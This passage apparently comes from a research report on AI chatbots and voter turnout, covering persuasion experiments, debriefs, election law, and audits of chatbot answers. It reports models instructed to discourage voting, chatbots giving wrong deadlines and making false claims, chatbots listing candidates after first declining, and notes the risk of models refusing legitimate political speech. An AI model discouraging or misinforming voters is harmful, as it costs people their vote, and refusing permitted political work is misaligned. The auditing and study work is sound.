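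Consent is a more serious problem. Lin and colleagues told participants beforehand that the study was about how humans and AI interact, and that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental". But each model had instructions to promote one candidate and to change how likely the person was to vote. Nature Asia (2025) reported that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which is hard to reconcile with their being told it was neutral.

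APSA asks researchers considering deception whether they need it and whether people would refuse to take part if they knew the truth. Some probably would refuse to talk to a model that might discourage them from voting. The researchers could at least have left out the word "neutral".

In the debrief, Lin and colleagues disclosed the models' goals, reminded people of the importance of voting, and said that the messages were not impartial advice. They also explained the limits of generative AI and pointed people to official election websites and independent fact-checkers. In their supplement's paragraph on ethics, they do not describe a consent form or name a review board, although they told the model in some of the prompts for Canada and Poland that the study had ethical approval.

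The researchers dropped the discouraging instruction in those later experiments, but the reviewers who had questioned it did not object that it might keep people from voting.

### Does a debrief undo the effect?

The American experiment offers only indirect evidence on whether a debrief can reverse demobilization, because the average opponent did not become less willing to vote. Preference did change, and about 34% of that change remained after 41 days, according to the *Peer Review File*. If participants got the debrief at the end of the first session, it did not fully erase the effect. Changes in preference also fade without a debrief, so we can't tell how much of the decline the debrief caused.

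A debrief also doesn't reach people who leave early. Of the 2,457 Americans who completed the initial questions, 151 did not finish the study. Some of them may have read the model's arguments without learning what it had been instructed to do. Researchers can reduce this problem by collecting contact details at the start and sending everyone the debrief.

A short reminder to vote would probably be too weak to reverse a two-point fall, since even social pressure mail raises turnout by less than two points on average in major American elections. Helping people make a concrete plan to vote seems more promising, because planning worked well in the petition experiments.

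A debrief that works also hides the effect researchers are trying to measure. Suppose a chat lowers turnout by two points and the debrief restores 1.5 of them. Voting records then show a fall of only half a point, which takes 16 times as many people to detect as a two-point fall. Researchers who want to protect participants therefore have to estimate the harm by asking them, before the debrief, how likely they are to vote. They can ask again after the debrief and offer more help to anyone whose answer is still lower than it was before the chat. The voting records then serve mainly to check for lasting harm.

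### What the law forbids

The Voting Rights Act covers even failed attempts to intimidate voters, as in the New Hampshire robocall case. Researchers therefore could not defend a threatening message by showing that it kept no one from voting.

An honest argument that one vote rarely decides an election is not a threat. Montana's commissioner dismissed claims that the universities' mailer had coerced voters or given them incorrect information about election procedures. But he referred the mailer's use of the state seal to a county attorney as possible impersonation of a public officer. A chatbot that posed as an election official could raise the same issue.

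The law is harder to follow with a chatbot because the chatbot writes new text for each person. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, the models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to be truthful. If a model gives someone a false registration deadline, the researchers have misinformed a voter, even if they didn't intend to. They could block the model from discussing dates, polling places and eligibility, and give people a link to the election office instead.

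A persuasion arm may also count as campaigning. Its chatbot explicitly tells people whom to vote for, and Montana treated the mailer as campaign spending even though it did not do so. The rules vary by state, and California's regulator dismissed a case about a similar mailing by the same researchers. Anyone planning a test in several states would need legal advice for each.

### Safer substitutes

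| Substitute | What participants could lose | What researchers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Petitions | A signature | Evidence about voting, which takes more effort and planning |
| People who have already voted | Nothing in that election | Any effect on turnout in that election |
| People who can't vote | No vote | A voting habit that the chat could weaken |
| Invented elections | A few cents | Most of the voter's sense of duty |
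| Withholding encouragement | A nudge to vote | Evidence about active discouragement |
| Holdouts from existing campaigns | A message they would otherwise have received | Control over what the message says |

With petitions, researchers can reverse the harm by showing the petition again after the debrief, so that anyone the chat discouraged can still sign. If 40% of people sign after a neutral chat, about 1,500 people per arm are enough to detect a five-percentage-point fall. APSA considers petitions a minimal risk in democracies that protect political rights, but warns that signing one can expose people to reprisals under authoritarian governments.

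Researchers can test demobilization on people who have voted early without affecting that vote, but those people might discourage a housemate who hasn't voted yet. Testing after the polls close avoids this. In both cases, researchers can measure only attitudes, other political acts and plans for the next election. They can also test for changes in cynicism or interest among people who can't vote, such as non-citizens, although some of them will gain the vote later.

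Researchers could run an invented election in which they give each person $2, charge 50 cents to vote, and pay a prize to everyone on the winning side. They would then control every term of Riker and Ordeshook's voting equation except civic duty. People would feel little duty to vote in an invented election, so a chatbot that weakens that feeling in real elections could appear harmless in the experiment.

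Withholding encouragement is safer than discouraging people, but it measures mobilization and can't show what a discouraging chat would do.

Researchers could reasonably start with petitions and invented elections. If those show no large fall in participation, they could test ordinary AI answers before a real election, with informed consent and a sample spread across many districts. Turnout data arrive too late to stop a harmful study, so researchers should check how likely participants say they are to vote after the first few hundred chats, and stop if that likelihood drops sharply compared with the neutral arm.

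Random holdouts do not require researchers to create a new message, and if a campaign's texts discourage voting, the holdout protects the people who are not sent them. APSA does not usually apply its principle on political impact to interventions by third parties, but it warns researchers not to use partnerships to evade responsibility.

Slough considers this too lenient, because random assignment changes who gets the message. In the Wisconsin texting campaign, a holdout of 220,000 people could in theory shift the margin by 440,000 votes, enough to fail the strict test in any close race. That seems far too pessimistic for a text that fewer than 1% of recipients answered. If withholding the text changed turnout by at most one percentage point, and all the affected voters favored the same side, the margin would shift by at most 2,200 votes. A holdout of 20,000 would reduce that to 200, but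 the study then could not detect a turnout difference smaller than one point.

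## Can a model be tested without human participants?

Without involving voters, researchers can measure how often a model discourages people from voting, how often it gets voting rules wrong, and whether it refuses to write material meant to keep people home. These tests are inexpensive and put nobody's vote at risk. They can't measure an effect on participation, because nobody reads the answers and then decides whether to vote. Simulated voters can't yet replace real ones for this purpose. In the one simulation checked here against a real turnout experiment, a message's direct effect was ten times as large as in the experiment.

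### Coding ordinary answers

Auditors can write questions that voters might ask, such as "Is it worth voting?" or "Aren't they all the same?", collect many answers and sort them into categories by fixed rules. Social scientists call this coding. A scheme for demobilization might have three main codes:

| Code | What counts | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Discouragement | Stating or implying that voting is pointless or not worth the trouble | "Your state isn't competitive, so you could reasonably skip this one." |
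| False balance | Treating candidates as equivalent where their positions differ | "Both have mixed records on taxes," when one would raise them and the other would cut them |
| Missing practical help | Leaving out something the person needs in order to vote | Explaining how to register without giving the deadline |

In Riker and Ordeshook's equation, false balance lowers B and missing help raises C. Discouragement can act on p, C or D.

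Auditors need to code accuracy separately from discouragement, because a true answer can also discourage people from voting. If they counted the statement that one vote almost never decides a presidential election as an error, they would reward models for exaggerating. They could instead record whether the answer also mentions closer contests on the same ballot, which gives the voter an accurate reason to turn out.

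Auditors should also ask each question while posing as a supporter of each party. If the model discourages voting in 2% of its answers to one party's supporters and 8% of its answers to the other's, it could lower turnout more for the second party, even though the average of 5% looks modest.

De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) provide the most useful published example of a coding scheme in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation. In June 2026 they put 2,400 prompts to six models, half in English and half in Spanish. A quarter of the prompts contained false or misleading claims, for example about voting machines or noncitizen voters. They coded the answers to these prompts on a scale from refuting the claim and pointing to a reliable source, through ambiguity, to endorsing the claim and encouraging the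 user to act on it.

The models refuted 91% of the claims in English and 89% in Spanish, and endorsed 1% and 2%. They did worse on vaguer concerns than on well-known fraud stories. Five of the six failed to refute a leading question about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. "They're all the same" is even vaguer, so models that refute fraud claims may not refute it.

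### Agreement between coders

Two people may disagree about whether an answer is discouraging, so researchers have both of them code the same sample independently. Their rate of agreement can be misleading when discouragement is rare. Suppose each coder flags 50 of 1,000 answers, but only 20 answers are flagged by both. They agree on 94% of the sample because neither flags 920 of the answers, yet each coder misses most of the answers the other flagged.

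Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two coders who each flag 5% of answers at random would agree 90.5% of the time (0.05² + 0.95²). With observed agreement of 94%, kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The coders should clarify their rules and try again.

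In de la Fuente and colleagues' study, seven analysts coded the answers to practical voting questions by hand after a language model had checked them for possible errors. The analysts then independently rechecked 300 answers. For the prompts with false claims, a language model did all the coding, and analysts checked 5% of its decisions and judged it 92% to 100% accurate. Five percent of 600 answers is 30, and even a perfect score on 30 is compatible with an error rate of about 10%.

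Even a small error rate in coding can greatly inflate the measured rate of a rare behaviour. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are discouraging, and a model codes 95% of each kind correctly. It flags 19 of the 20 discouraging answers, but also 49 of the 980 harmless ones. The measured rate would be 6.8%, when the true rate is 2%. People should therefore read every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest. It also makes sense to code the answers with a model from a different developer, since a model might overlook faults in its own answers.

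One answer per question is not enough, because a model can respond differently each time. If 1% of its answers are discouraging, auditors need about 300 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They should also repeat the test during a campaign. Sarah Cen and colleagues collected 16 million answers to election questions from language models in 2024 and found that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted over time, according to Fortune (2025).

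### When, where and how to vote

Errors about when, where and how to vote are easier to check for than discouragement, because auditors can compare each answer with official rules.

During the 2026 midterm campaign, a consultancy tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, McQue reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the story. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

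Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Assuming all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface instead of the public website. The nonprofit said it had compared the two and found similar answers. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. OpenAI criticized a different test, in which NPR reporters asked five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York. All five declined at first, but four later gave lists to two fictional voters, one liberal and one conservative,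 which an audit of only the first replies would have missed.

De la Fuente and colleagues found that 12% of English answers to practical questions were wrong or outdated, and another 16% were incomplete or unclear. In Spanish, 18% were wrong or outdated, and only 55% were both accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English. GPT-5.5 did best in English, with 89% of its answers accurate and complete. Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61%, and twice gave the wrong date for Election Day, though the researchers had to test it by a different method from the others.

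Some of these errors make voters overconfident. Five of the six models gave Arizona voters an outdated deadline of five business days after the election to fix a problem with their ballot signature. The law for 2026 allows five calendar days, so a voter who trusted the chatbot could be two days late. Other errors make voting seem harder than it is. Models often listed only registered voters and notaries as eligible witnesses for a Minnesota absentee ballot, although any adult citizen has been eligible since 2024, and a voter who can't find a notary might give up.

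Democracy Reporting International, which tested chatbots before the 2024 European elections, warned that wrong information about requirements could deter people from voting. Fortune (2024) reported on another test, in early 2024, in which four of five chatbots wrongly claimed that Nevada voters could not register in the last weeks before an election. Auditors should record whether each error makes the rules seem too strict or too generous, since the two call for different follow-up tests.

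The wording of the question also affects the results. Utah asks voters to write four identification digits on mail ballots, but in 2026 officials can use the signature if the digits are missing. When researchers asked directly about the rule, 10 of 12 answers explained the signature option. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 mentioned the digits and 4 explained the signature option. Most voters would ask the broader question because they don't know the rule exists.

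### Why audits give different error rates

*AI and Elections* (2026), by States United, a nonprofit that works on election administration, has the most encouraging results. The study found factual errors in 6.9% of answers from Google AI and 8.2% from ChatGPT in September and October 2025, but none in January and February 2026. At the other extreme, a Forum AI study found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of election answers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

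| Audit | Date | Chatbots or models | Answers with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | Sept–Oct 2025 | 2 | 6.9% and 8.2% |
| States United, second round | Jan–Feb 2026 | 2 | 0% |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | 4 | Nearly 36% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | 6 | 12% in English, 18% in Spanish |
| Innovating for the Public Good | Oct 2026 | 7 | 13.9% |

These figures don't show that chatbots got worse during 2026, because the studies asked different kinds of questions. States United asked mostly simple ones, such as when a state's general election would take place. De la Fuente and colleagues asked many questions about unusual local rules, in ten states they had chosen partly because the rules had recently changed. Forum AI's questions came from a wider study of the news.

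States United's improvement is also less certain than it looks. The second round had more kinds of questions but covered three states instead of six. At least 79 of its 402 responses were lists of links, because Google AI stopped writing summaries for many election questions partway through the study. Even if the other 323 were full answers, finding no errors in them is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1%.

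The accurate answers also left out information. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in 39.4% of its responses, and omitted declared candidates from 88.9% of its lists of people running for governor. Google AI mentioned the official site in 55.6% of its written summaries but in none of the lists of links. A voter who gets a correct explanation of registration but no link still has to find out where to register.

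None of these error rates converts directly into lost votes. Pew's survey suggests that about eight million Americans asked chatbots practical questions about the midterms. If each asked once and 5.9% of the answers were misleading, about 470,000 people received a misleading answer. That would mean 4,700 lost votes if one in 100 of them failed to vote as a result, or 47,000 if one in ten did. The auditors had no way to measure how many failed to vote for this reason. Many voters are already registered or check the date elsewhere. The number of misleading answers is also uncertain, because an average across products gives Copilot as much weight as ChatGPT, which far more people use.

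### Simulated voters

Some researchers replace people with language models that play voters. Shirani and Bayati (2025), in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, used this method to recreate a Facebook experiment on 61 million users. In that experiment, published in 2012, some people saw a message encouraging them to vote, and others saw the same message with pictures of friends who had voted. The simulation, called LLM-SocioPol, worked as follows:

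1. The researchers took the ages, jobs and other details of about 20,000 people from US Census data, and randomly matched each person to an account in a real Twitter network.
2. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, gave each simulated voter a political stance that included a voting habit, such as "Slight center-left, rarely votes".
3. One of three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then played each voter, with the more capable versions playing people with more education and more demanding jobs.
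4. In each session, the simulated voter saw up to five posts, could like or reply to them, and rated its likelihood of voting from 0 to 4. In the treatment groups, a banner encouraging people to vote appeared just above this question. The social version also listed followed users who planned to vote.
5. On election day, the model received the voter's stance and latest rating, and answered 1 for voting or 0 for staying home.

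The researchers ran the whole simulation five times and compared the results with the Facebook experiment:

| | Facebook users | Simulated voters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the social message on turnout | +0.39 points | +3.9 points |
| Effect of the plain message | None detected | +1.2 points when everyone saw it |
| Votes gained through other users for each vote gained directly | About 4.7 | About 0.4 |

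The simulation correctly ranked the social message above the plain one, and some of the effect spread between users. But the direct effect was ten times too large, and the spread was far too small relative to it, so dividing all the simulated effects by ten would not correct them.

Shirani and Bayati suggest several reasons for the gap. The simulated voters saw the message over about 30 days, while Facebook users saw it only on election day. The simulated voters had no jobs, children or competing news to distract them. They also never met anyone in person, which could explain why so little of the effect spread.

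The correct ranking is also weaker evidence than it seems. The Facebook results had been public for more than a decade, so GPT-4.1 may well have learned from its training text that messages about friends work better. A fairer test would be to have the model predict the results of a turnout experiment before anyone publishes them.

A more basic problem is that the researchers wrote much of the outcome into the prompts. A model that has just read that its character "rarely votes" and has a voting likelihood of 2 out of 4 tends to give an answer that fits that description. Shirani and Bayati conclude that stated intentions were a reliable guide to voting in the simulation, but the election-day prompt told the model to consider its stated intention. Rogers and Aida's surveys showed that real people are much less consistent in doing what they say they will.

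Researchers cannot yet check a simulation of demobilization against human results, because no AI experiment on people has established a fall in turnout. LLM-SocioPol tested only messages that encourage voting. Simulating more voters would narrow the margin of error but would not make the model behave more like a real electorate.

Simulations are more useful for checking a study's design. Researchers can run the same artificial society twice, once with the message for everyone and once without it, which is impossible in a real election. The social message raised turnout by 5.6 points in that comparison, but an ordinary experiment inside the simulation measured only 3.9, because some of the effect spread to the control group. Anyone planning a chatbot experiment among people who know each other could use a simulation to find a design that misses less of the effect.

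### Requests to write discouraging material

A campaign could also use a model to write messages that discourage the other side's supporters from voting. Developers test whether a model will help with this by sending it harmful requests and counting how often it refuses. They should test legitimate requests as well, since a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

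Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to all but about one (99.8%). In longer simulated conversations about running influence operations, such as campaigns with fake personas, they responded appropriately 94% and 90% of the time, respectively. The drop suggests that testing only single requests overstates how well a model behaves.

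Anthropic later introduced a set of longer conversations about election integrity, in which Claude Opus 5 had fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8. The company also found that the safety instructions on its public website made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the developer interface without them, so auditors need to report whether they used the website or the developer interface. A newer model is not always safer. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1's general safety test results as mixed compared with those for Mythos 5.

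These scores cover many kinds of election misuse. Anthropic has cited requests for voter-suppression tactics as an example of what it tests, but the 2026 scores don't show separately how often the models refused them. Developers could publish that refusal rate, with separate figures for requests for false information about voting, threats, and arguments for staying home.

Arguments for staying home are the hardest to classify. A message with a false election date is clearly harmful. But opposition parties sometimes call for a boycott of an election they consider unfair, and a model that refused to help them would be restricting ordinary political speech. An honest attack on a candidate's record is also legitimate, even if it discourages some of that candidate's supporters. A refusal rate depends on which of these messages the developer counts as harmful.

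Refusals also show only how a model responds to people who set out to discourage others from participating. A model could refuse every such request and still tell a hesitant voter that her vote won't matter, so developers need to classify its ordinary answers as well.

### From answers to turnout

Tests of answers are especially good for comparing versions of a model. Suppose 4% of the old version's answers to questions about voting are discouraging, compared with 2% of the new version's. With about 1,140 independent answers from each, auditors would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If reading a discouraging answer lowers a person's chance of voting by two percentage points, the two versions' effects on turnout would differ by only 0.04 percentage points, and a human experiment would need 24.5 million people per arm to detect that.

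The two-point effect is hypothetical, and coding a model's answers can't measure the real effect. But auditors can help researchers measure it by finding the answers most worth testing. Researchers could then compare two answers rather than two whole models, showing one group a common discouraging answer and another group an equally accurate one that also mentions closer local races. If the difference in turnout is two points, 9,800 people per group would be enough to detect it. Researchers could first test whether the same two answers affect petition signing.
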